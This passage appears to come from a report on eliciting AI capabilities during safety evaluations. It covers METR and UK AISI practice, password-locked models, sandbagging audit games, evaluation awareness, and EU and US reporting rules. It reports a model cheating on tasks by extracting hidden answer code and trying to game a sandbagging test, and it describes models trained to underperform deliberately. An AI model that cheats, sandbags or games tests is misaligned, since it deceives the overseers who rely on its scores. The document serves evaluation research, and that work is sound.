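METR calls these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". At the time it had not run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the three types behave as it expects.

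A failure caused by the model's habits is probably spurious if an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct it, and if the model consistently errs in the same direction. A model that always underestimates the difficulty of tasks has a bad habit, which a sentence in the prompt may fix. If it sometimes overestimates the difficulty and sometimes underestimates it, the problem is more likely to be poor judgement, which is a real failure.

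In-context examples can correct either of the fixable types of failure. Examples that show the answer format usually fix a spurious failure. Worked solutions that help with one kind of problem but make the model worse at others are a trade-off, so the evaluator should choose them using the development set and not change them afterward.

METR counts ethical refusals as spurious failures because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. This makes sense if attackers might obtain the weights, or if the question is only what the model can do. But counting a refused run as a success assumes that the model could have completed the task, which nobody has tested. It is better to rerun the task on a model that doesn't refuse, so that the score measures ability. If the released model's refusals hold up well, this score will be higher than what ordinary users can get.

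To check for overfitting, the evaluator compares the two sets of tasks. A much higher score on the development set suggests that the prompt or the tools have become too specialised, especially if the model also fails in different ways on the test set. The remedy is to test a less specialised version and see whether it does better. METR lists several other warning signs:

- The model often fails easy tasks, which suggests poor elicitation.
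- It sometimes succeeds on very hard tasks, which may mean that a lucky guess is enough.
- Its scores on one task vary wildly between runs, for example 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10.
- The total score falls significantly after the researchers exclude or repeat some runs.

METR treats the last of these as evidence that someone is gaming the test, because a developer may benefit from a low score on a dangerous skill. Generous corrections err toward a high score, which is safer when testing for danger but would be misleading when comparing products.

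### What METR and the UK AI Security Institute do now

METR still works in much the same order, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It tries a model on a small development set, chooses a scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and runs it step by step) and fixes spurious failures. It then runs the model six times independently on each task in a larger test set, for a total of about 1,000 runs. Language models and keyword searches flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people review them. METR also checks that the model had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks. The main difference from the 2024 guidelines is that this description does not mention fine-tuning.

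A scaffold built for one company's models does not always do better than a general one. In February, METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. It compared them on time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Claude Code did better than METR's scaffold for Claude Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of resampled datasets, and Codex did better for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR also found spurious failures in which the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

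Successes need the same scrutiny as failures. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how the evaluators treated these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
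|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Like a refusal, a run in which the model cheats does not show whether it could have solved the task without the shortcut. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat, so it is worth closing the loophole, clarifying the rules and rerunning the task.

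UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that the institute's teams share. Researchers set a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study and guard against leaks between training and test data. They then fix glaring failures and try every prompting technique that might help. They also report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. UK AISI uses the same experiments to estimate what attackers with different levels of skill, subject knowledge and computing power could achieve.

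Evaluators do not agree on how to divide the tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests a three-way split as a starting point: two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. METR instead uses a small development set and a larger test set. METR's division seems better for a small benchmark. If a benchmark has 100 tasks and the evaluator keeps 25 for the final score, a result of 50% has a margin of error of nearly 20 points. The network says that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of each set matters more.

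### In-context examples among the other methods

The main methods of elicitation differ in the access they need, and each can miss abilities that another would find.

| Method | Access needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| In-context examples | Control of the prompt, and someone who can write correct examples | Abilities that need tools, or that the model withholds despite the examples |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Control of the prompt or the reasoning setting | Facts and skills that more thought cannot supply |
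| Repeated attempts | Many runs, and a way to recognise a success | Skills that almost never appear by chance |
| Tools and scaffolds | An interface that supports tools, a secure test environment and a large token budget | Abilities hidden by refusals or by faults in the scaffold |
| Helpful-only model | The developer's cooperation, or the weights | Failures that have nothing to do with refusal |
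| Fine-tuning | The weights or a fine-tuning service, with good demonstrations or a way to grade answers | Abilities beyond those in the demonstrations, and gains from tools |

In-context examples need the least access, since anyone who can write a prompt can use them. This makes them a natural early step, and a realistic one when the likely attacker is an ordinary customer. Their main weakness is that the model can fail to use them.

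Repeated attempts work well if the model already succeeds now and then. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. If each has a 0.1% chance, 20 attempts give only a 2% chance. The user must also be able to tell which attempt succeeded, which is easy when the goal is a program that runs, but hard when it is a plan that nobody can safely test.

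A larger token budget allows more attempts or one longer attempt. AISI found that about 8% of the tasks in its set of short hacking exercises needed budgets of at least 10 million tokens. Tasks that take a person longer also need more tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which often matter most for safety.

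In METR's February test, by contrast, raising Claude Opus 4.5's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result. The findings are compatible because AISI started from much smaller budgets and tested different tasks and models.

Testing a helpful-only model requires the most cooperation from the developer, because usually only the developer has one. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol to test, presumably one with fewer safeguards, along with access to the model's unedited reasoning. Removing refusals does not fix failures caused by a missing tool or a misread instruction, or poor answers from a model that was willing to help.

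Even a thorough test can miss the skill it is meant to measure. AISI ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack aimed at operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first, so its failure is little evidence about its skill with industrial systems. An evaluator could test that skill directly by starting the model at the later stage.

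### Password-locked models

Evaluators rarely know everything a model can do, so they can't tell whether a method has found all of its abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding a known ability and measuring how much of it each method recovered.

To lock a model, the researchers fine-tuned it on good answers to prompts that contained a password and on a much weaker model's answers to prompts that didn't. Most of the prompts without the password contained a wrong password or an unrelated sentence instead, so that the model would learn to respond only to the correct password. The password contained nothing useful for the task. After training, the model performed well with the password and imitated the weaker model without it.

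They did this for four main tasks:

| Task | Model they locked | Weak model it imitated | Problems | Source of good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | 3,837 | GPT-4 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia 1B | 12,500 | GPT-4 |
| Explaining errors in code | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | 3,726 | Reference explanations |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | 15,439 | Correct answers |

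They then tried to unlock the models by fine-tuning them on demonstrations without the password. On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration, repeated many times in training, was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and hundreds more added little. Recovering performance on MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations.

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that long answers give the model more information and are harder to memorise. A model that guesses on a four-option multiple-choice question will be right a quarter of the time, so one correct letter hardly distinguishes good behaviour from bad, while a working program is much clearer evidence.

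More demonstrations did not make up for poor ones. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the unlocked models did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their performance with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test. The same problem will arise whenever a model may be better than the people who write its demonstrations.

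After training on 512 demonstrations from a single area of mathematics, the model also recovered its performance in the other areas. This usually worked even if each area had its own password, though the results for MMLU varied by subject.

If evaluators have no good demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer, they can use reinforcement learning. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the model's ability to write code and explain errors. It worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia 1B so closely that it produced hardly any correct solutions to learn from.

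These results may be too optimistic, because the locking process trained each model to do the task well when given the password, which may have kept the good behaviour easy to recover. Very small models trained from the start with the lock in place needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, though the total was still small. An ability that a model learned in pretraining but has never used in a conversation could be harder to elicit.

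### Fine-tuning compared with examples

In the MMLU experiment, every prompt contained one worked question with its correct answer, both when the researchers locked the model and when they tested it. Without the password, the model still answered like the weaker model, so the example alone did not reveal the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that few-shot prompting is sometimes not enough to elicit a capability, whereas fine-tuning usually is, even with little data. They also cite Mosbach and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning very rarely needed more data than few-shot prompting.

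The experiment is a fair but narrow warning, because its prompts had only one example and training had taught the model to answer badly despite it. Ten or 100 correct examples might have overcome the lock, just as long runs of examples overcome some models' refusals. The researchers say their models are a poor fit for evaluating prompt-based methods, because they made no special effort to make the locks resist such methods.

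For ordinary models the comparison is closer. As the first section described, some many-shot prompts beat fine-tuning on thousands of examples from the same dataset. The difference probably depends on why the model doesn't show the ability when given a plain prompt. Examples clarify the task for a model that doesn't understand it, but if a model was trained to answer badly, more training is a more direct remedy because it changes the weights that produce the bad answers.

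An evaluator with enough access should try both prompting and fine-tuning, using the same correct answers first as examples in the prompt and then as training data, and testing on new questions each time. If fine-tuning on a few answers gives a much higher score, the prompt failed to elicit some of the model's capability. The comparison is clearest with very few answers, because a large set may teach the model a new skill.

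### Models that underperform deliberately

Password-locked models can also stand in for models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest between two teams of researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. The red team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password had to raise each model's score by at least 10 points on at least one task. The other three models did not sandbag but could have distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

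In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes on the models' activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly: it missed one of the two sandbaggers and labeled all three honest models as sandbaggers. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 demonstrations written by Claude Opus 4.1. It then classified two of the five correctly, still slightly worse than guessing.

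Prompting failed largely because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to copy the answers of a real weaker model, so their mistakes looked like honest mistakes. Sandbaggers that had learned from instructions to underperform were easier to catch. Probes did better than prompts and transcripts on one sandbagger, but the honest models' odd habits also triggered the probes.

Fine-tuning was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It also sometimes raised the scores of honest models, so a rise did not prove that a model had been holding back. This is a serious problem when testing for deception, but it matters much less when measuring capability, because the evaluator wants the higher score whatever the reason for the lower one.

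However, the demonstration had to come from the test task. When Taylor and colleagues trained the models on tasks where they had not been holding back, the sandbagging remained. Training them not to refuse did not remove it either, so using a helpful-only model offers little protection against sandbagging. Greenblatt and colleagues did find that demonstrations from one subject unlocked others, but their model was also locked on the subject that supplied the demonstrations, so the training had bad behaviour to correct. There is no such behaviour to correct when a sandbagging model already answers the training questions honestly.

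An evaluator worried about sandbagging should therefore write at least one good demonstration for each kind of task in the test. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this method for now. They caution that their evidence comes from only ten models across a trial game and the final game, and that both sandbagging models in the final game were based on Llama 3.3 70B. They also caution that an ability might be harder to elicit from a model with its own reasons to hide it than from a password-locked one.

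### Whether models recognise tests

To hold back only on tests, a model must be able to tell them from ordinary use. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol and reasoning about the evaluation environment. METR did not report that the model used this knowledge to lower its score, and the cheating it found would have raised the score.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, has looked for sandbagging in the same model. Forkast, a news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game one of these tests but completely misjudged its purpose in about 70% of the relevant samples, and so chose strategies that didn't work. If this account is right, the model adapted its behaviour to the test, but often did so badly. This is only mildly reassuring, because a later model may identify a test's purpose more accurately.

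Earlier models sometimes made the opposite mistake. In METR's February comparison, GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by offering further help to a nonexistent user, which METR took as a sign that the model did not realise it was in an automated test. Such mistakes can also lower a score, for instance if the model waits for an approval that never comes, but a sentence in the prompt may be enough to correct them.

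IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from the text in which a model reasons before it answers, and warns that developers may move to designs that no longer produce readable reasoning. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that even when the reasoning is readable, a model may recognise a test without saying so, and that measuring unspoken awareness is still an open research problem.

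In-context examples could make it easier for a model to recognize that it is being tested. Few real users begin with 50 neatly formatted questions and answers, so a long few-shot prompt may look more like a benchmark than a prompt without examples does. Evaluators could test this by presenting the same material as a realistic document or conversation. If this changes the score more than ordinary layout changes do, the model may be reacting to the appearance of a test.

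### When to stop, and how much margin to add

No amount of work can show that every other prompt would fail, so an evaluator needs a rule for stopping. The evidence above supports stopping when all of these are true:

1. No spurious failures remain on the development set, and the evaluator has dealt with the other major types or, failing that, the top five.
2. Doubling the token budget or the number of attempts no longer raises the development score by more than chance variation. The evaluator has checked this separately for the longest tasks.
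3. Fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations of each kind of task does not clearly beat the best prompt.
4. The same procedure, applied to a password-locked model, recovers most of the ability that the password reveals.

The first condition and the idea behind the fourth come from METR, though METR suggests the locked model as an optional check. The second follows AISI, which is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's performance has stopped rising. The third comes from the experiments on hidden abilities.

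A model's score can stay level when its token budget increases, yet rise with a still larger budget. AISI has a simulated cyber attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who counted only completed attacks and doubled the budget from 5 million to 10 million tokens would have seen no change and stopped too early. Measuring how far the model gets, as well as whether it finishes, makes this mistake less likely.

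Many evaluators can't meet all four conditions. An outside tester without fine-tuning access has to skip the third, and can run the fourth only on some other model. The score may still be useful, but it needs a larger safety margin to allow for what better elicitation would have found. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires such margins when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, according to Apollo Research (2026). The code also requires elicitation that minimises the risk of sandbagging.

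There is no standard formula for the size of the margin. One reasonable method is to base it on how much later work raised the scores of similar models. Suppose a model completes 60 of 200 test tasks, or 30%, with a 95% interval of 24% to 37%, and that a second team with more time had raised the scores of two earlier models by 7 and 12 points. Adding the larger gain to the top of the interval gives 49%. If the developer had decided that 40% would be dangerous, the measured 30% would not be low enough to rule out the danger.

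METR recommends having another team try to improve the score significantly, which measures the gap directly instead of estimating it from older models. The extra work is worthwhile when a score is close to a threshold. Gains on older models may also underestimate the gap, since newer models benefit more from large token budgets.

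## Reporting the result and using it in decisions

The people who act on a test result, such as company executives, regulators or customers, usually did not see the test being run. They need enough detail to judge what the score covers, whether they can compare it with another model's score, and how far it might rise with more work. European Union law now applies to some of this detail. Elsewhere, disclosure depends mostly on voluntary guidance and developers' promises.

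### What to report

For a test that uses in-context examples, evaluators should report at least:

- the exact model version, the company that hosted it, the reasoning setting, and whether filters and other safeguards were on
- the full baseline prompt and the score it produced
- the number of examples, their source, and how the evaluators chose and ordered them
- any other elicitation, including tools, token budgets, fine-tuning and helpful-only models
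- the number of attempts per question and the rule for combining them
- separate counts of refusals, blocked requests and invalid answers
- how the grader worked and how often it agreed with people
- the uncertainty in the score, and which sources of variation it includes
- what the evaluators tried and abandoned, and what they did not try

Most of this agrees with the July 2026 guidance of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The hosting company belongs on the list because the same model can have materially different capabilities depending on who runs it, for instance if one company shortens the context window or stores the weights less precisely. The Network also asks evaluators to justify having safeguards on or off, describe any attempt to jailbreak the model, and keep complete logs of the model's and the grader's responses.

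The guidance is less helpful for refusals because it excludes automated refusal testing and the interpretation of results. Evaluators who publish a refusal curve therefore have to decide for themselves what to include. At a minimum, readers need the number of requests at each point on the curve, the length of the longest prompt, and the results of the harmless-example and length-matched controls.

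Here is a short model entry with invented numbers:

- Model: Example-4, version of 12 May, high reasoning setting, hosted by its developer with filters off. The evaluators also tested a helpful-only version.
- Test: 200 short-answer questions on laboratory troubleshooting, with one attempt at each. The automatic grader agreed with specialists on 97 of 100 answers.
- Prompts: The baseline asks for step-by-step reasoning and has no examples. The second prompt adds 16 examples that specialists wrote for this test. The evaluators chose them from eight candidate sets, using 100 separate questions.
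- Tried and abandoned: 64 examples, which scored no higher on the separate questions.
- Not tried: fine-tuning, tools, repeated attempts, and more than 64 examples.

| | Released model, baseline | Released model, 16 examples | Helpful-only model, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 96 | 124 |
| Wrong | 50 | 54 | 72 |
| Refused | 80 | 50 | 4 |
| Score, refusals counted as wrong | 35% | 48% | 62% |
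| 95% interval, from the sample of questions only | 29–42% | 41–55% | 55–68% |

The 16 examples made the released model refuse 30 fewer questions, and a customer using this prompt could get 48% if no filter intervened. The 62% is the better estimate of what the model can do, but it could still be too low because the evaluators did not try the other methods they list. Readers could not have worked out any of this if the evaluators had published only the 35%.

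### Why scores from different prompts don't compare

The results of Aali and colleagues, given earlier, show that comparing scores obtained with different prompts can reverse a ranking. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Gemini 2.0 Flash by 3.4 points with the plain baseline prompt and by 3.2 points when both models reasoned step by step. If Google had published Gemini's score with reasoning (66.2%) and Anthropic had published Claude's score without it (64.8%), Gemini would have appeared to lead by 1.4 points.

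The same problem arises when a company compares two of its own releases. Say an old model scored 40% with last year's prompt and a new one scores 55% with this year's. If the old model scores 50% when evaluators rerun it with the new prompt, the prompt accounts for 10 of the 15 points. Without the rerun, the company would overestimate how fast its models are improving, and any forecast of when they will become dangerous would be wrong too.

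Even when evaluators choose a different prompt for each model to bring out its best performance, the network's guidance is to keep the graders and scoring rules the same, so that a comparison reflects the outputs themselves. METR published its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol under three rules for counting runs in which the model cheated, so anyone comparing it with an earlier model can use the same rule for both.

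Evaluators should report two scores for every release, one with the same prompt used for every model and one with the best prompt they found for that model. The first score shows the trend across releases, and the second is the one to use for assessing risk. If the developer still has the old model, it is also worth rerunning that model with the new model's best prompt.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

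Article 55 is short, so most of the detail comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may follow the code or show compliance with the law in another way. From 2 August 2026, according to the same overview, the European Commission could enforce the rules by demanding information, requiring access to a model or ordering a recall. The code is voluntary, but following it is a way to meet a legal duty, which makes its commitments stronger than an ordinary company policy.

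The part of the code that matters here is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It defines elicitation as technical work to enhance a model's capabilities, tendencies and effects so that evaluators can measure the full range "that can likely be attained". Companies that sign the code commit to the following:

| Subject | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Strength of elicitation | "At least a state-of-the-art level", by such means as fine-tuning, tools, test-time compute and prompt engineering |
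| Point of comparison | Match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors, and match the expected use of the model |
| Model access | Give evaluators the versions with the fewest safeguards, "such as a helpful-only model version, if it exists" |
| Refusals | Pay for engineering work to find bugs and refusals that might lead to "artificially lowered capability estimates" |
| Safeguards | Test them under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, as far as the safety decision depends on them |
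| Time | Allow enough, with at least 20 business days suitable for most evaluations |

The elicitation commitment does not mention in-context examples, which presumably count as prompt engineering, and it does not say how many to try. The requirement to match misuse actors is more useful than a number would be. If ordinary customers can send a million tokens, a developer that tests refusals with five examples has not matched what those customers could do. But the words "as appropriate" and "if it exists" allow a developer to test without a helpful-only model.

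The reporting commitments cover much of the list at the start of this section. Before putting a model on the market, a company gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains how the company ran and scored each evaluation, "how the model was elicited", and how the scores compare across model versions and settings. The report also compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. For each relevant evaluation, it includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, which should let the AI Office see any examples in those prompts.

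The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Companies commit to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove material that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. If a public document doesn't give the number of examples, that is therefore not evidence that the developer withheld it from the AI Office.

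Comparability is particularly important when a company wants to treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model. It can do so if the new model scores no higher on suitable benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and there is no other reason to think the risk is greater. The company is then exempt from arranging an outside evaluation, publishing a summary of the report and updating it every six months. Suppose the reference model scored 50% after thorough elicitation and the new model scores 47% with a plain prompt. The new model would appear to qualify, even if it would score 58% with the same elicitation as the reference model.

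The code partly protects against this. It covers these benchmarks under the same measure as its other model evaluations, and companies following it must allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". But it does not explicitly require companies to use the same prompts for both models. An official reviewing such a claim should ask for the two prompts before looking at the scores.

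### Guidance in the United States and the United Kingdom

US federal guidance on this subject is voluntary. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), introduces a draft, NIST AI 800-2, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run them, and analyse and report the results. NIST took public comments until 31 March 2026. It asked, among other things, which practices are well established and which are only emerging, so it evidently did not regard the matter as settled. The international network's July guidance builds on this draft and still links to the initial version.

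NIST has also studied the uncertainty in benchmark scores by applying generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical methods, to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The method can estimate the difficulty of each question as well as the ability of each model, which helps separate chance in the selection of questions from chance in individual responses. NIST reports that in many cases this measures the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A small developer can manage without it, but it suits a test with several prompts, several sets of examples and repeated attempts, where a simple interval leaves out much of the variation.

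The UK and the US both belong to the network, and the UK's AI Security Institute also publishes its own elicitation protocol, described in the previous section. The network's guidance is not legally binding. It recommends that evaluators preregister their experiments by writing them down, and even draft the report, before they begin work on the model to be tested. This protects well against choosing whichever number of examples gives the most convenient score.

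### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

Anthropic can change the policy that sets out its commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has separate sections on what Risk Reports contain, how the company publishes and redacts them, and who outside the company reviews them.

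External review is the most relevant of these promises because a reviewer with access can check an elicitation method that the public never sees. Anthropic says that since version 3.2 of the policy, in April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review and approve the company's choice of reviewers. The company could revise this arrangement as it revised the earlier ones, so anyone who relies on the policy should note which version applied on the date of the test.

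OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that the company will confirm internally, and show externally, that its safeguards are sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, reports that the framework treats any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as a lower bound on its ability. It also reports two levels of testing, "Scalable Evaluations", which need few resources, and "Deep Dives", which are more rigorous and run less often. The commentary adds that the framework does not discuss the capability tests in detail. OpenAI therefore accepts that a single score can understate ability, but outsiders cannot tell from the framework how many prompts or examples a test will include.

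In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the EU code and with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The company says its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements in some respects, but outsiders have only its promise that it will follow those extra practices.

### Checking a system card

A system card describes a model's tests and safeguards, and the developer publishes it when releasing the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed about elicitation with the wording of the EU code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it credits Anthropic with reporting flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

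Pass@5 means that the model gets credit if any of its five attempts succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance, pass@5 is 67%, so a reader who mistook it for a single-attempt score would think the model more than three times as reliable as it is. This disclosure covers the number of attempts and part of the token budget, but not whether the prompts contained examples, how the graders counted refusals, or which version of the model was tested.

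Those are the three gaps to look for in any system card:

1. How many examples were in the prompt? "Few-shot" is not enough, since it could mean two or twenty. If the card gives a number, look for the zero-shot score next to it.
2. What happened to refusals? A card may report a low score on a dangerous subject and a high refusal rate in a different chapter, without saying whether the refusals caused the low score.
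3. Did the evaluators use a helpful-only model? If so, check whether it also had the examples, tools and token budget that the released model had. If it did not, the difference between the two scores has more than one cause.

A developer may have good reasons to leave some of this out, but doing so still makes the score less informative to the reader. Without the second and third items, a low score on a dangerous subject is hardly evidence of low ability.

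### From a score to a decision

In its example protocol for testing the risks of autonomous AI, METR proposes a procedure for using a capability score in decisions. A company first decides what probability of catastrophe it will accept and what level of capability would push the risk above that. It then measures the model, adjusts the score for improvements that further elicitation or training might bring, and compares the adjusted score with the threshold. The adjustment depends on the decision. A company about to release the weights has to allow for years of fine-tuning by other people, whereas one that keeps the model on its own servers can test it again later.

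The uncertainty matters as much as the score. Under METR's protocol, if a company has to be 95% confident that its model is below a threshold and the confidence interval includes that threshold, the company can either rerun all the tasks until the interval falls below the threshold or treat the model as above it.

Repeating the test makes it more likely that a result will fall below the threshold by chance, which is why METR calls for a correction for early stopping. If the true score is exactly at the threshold, one test has about a 2.5% chance of putting the whole 95% interval below it. If an evaluator adds equal batches of runs and checks after each one, the chance of this happening at least once in five checks is about 7%. The simplest remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance. Trying a new set of examples after each disappointing result has a similar effect and is harder for a reader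 to detect.

METR set a very conservative threshold for safety: it thought a catastrophe unlikely if a model's score on the protocol corresponds to tasks of less than one hour, even after training with up to four times the computing power. This threshold is little help with the leading models of 2026, since even METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was over 11 hours on a related measure.

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that recent test results for its upcoming Astra model, together with expert assessments, meant it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities". OpenAI acted on the possibility that the model had the capability without waiting for proof, which is the right approach for a dangerous skill. But this approach makes good elicitation more important, because a weak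 test can fail to find a danger and make it seem that the company has ruled it out.

A release decision also needs conditions for reopening it. Companies that sign the EU code commit to stating when their safety justification would no longer hold, and to updating the Model Report if the model's capabilities or tools change materially or if better evaluation methods appear. Raising the maximum prompt length from 200,000 tokens to 1 million should count as such a change for many-shot jailbreaking, since the old refusal curve would cover only a fifth of the new range. The publication of a prompt that does much better than the evaluators' best one should also count.

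METR warns about changing a test after a model has crossed the threshold. Better tests are often the sensible response, but a developer under commercial pressure may design them to produce the result it wants. Independent experts should therefore examine the new test, and the developer should publish the old result alongside the new one.

### How much to publish

Publishing the method lets other people find mistakes. Glazunov and Brand found the faulty tasks in Meta's hacking benchmark because they could rerun it. A secret benchmark with the same flaw might have misled its users for years. Publication also lets other developers adopt a good test and check whether a better prompt changes the result.

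There are two main objections to publishing the details of an evaluation. A detailed account of how evaluators overcame a model's refusals could help someone else do it. And once test questions and answers are on the internet, they can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory.

Neither is a good reason to withhold the items on the reporting list. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a test used 64 examples or that a model refused 40% of the questions, and these facts don't reveal any answers. The risk comes from publishing the harmful examples, the exact wording that worked, and the expert solutions to dangerous problems. Timm and colleagues published success rates without naming the techniques, which is about the right amount to disclose. Evaluators can give this material in full to a regulator or an outside reviewer under suitable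 security.

For harmless test questions, a good compromise is to publish a random sample and replace those questions in the next version. If 10 of 200 questions are faulty, a random sample of 20 has about a two-thirds chance of containing at least one. The sample has to be random because a developer that chose the questions could leave out the embarrassing ones.

Keeping the remaining questions secret takes some care. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new US programme that tests models on data they have not been exposed to, starting with models that process both images and text. But sending secret questions to a company's own servers reveals them to the company. Under the EU code, companies commit not to undermine outside evaluations by storing or analysing the inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. Evaluators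 elsewhere should get the same promise in writing before sending any questions.
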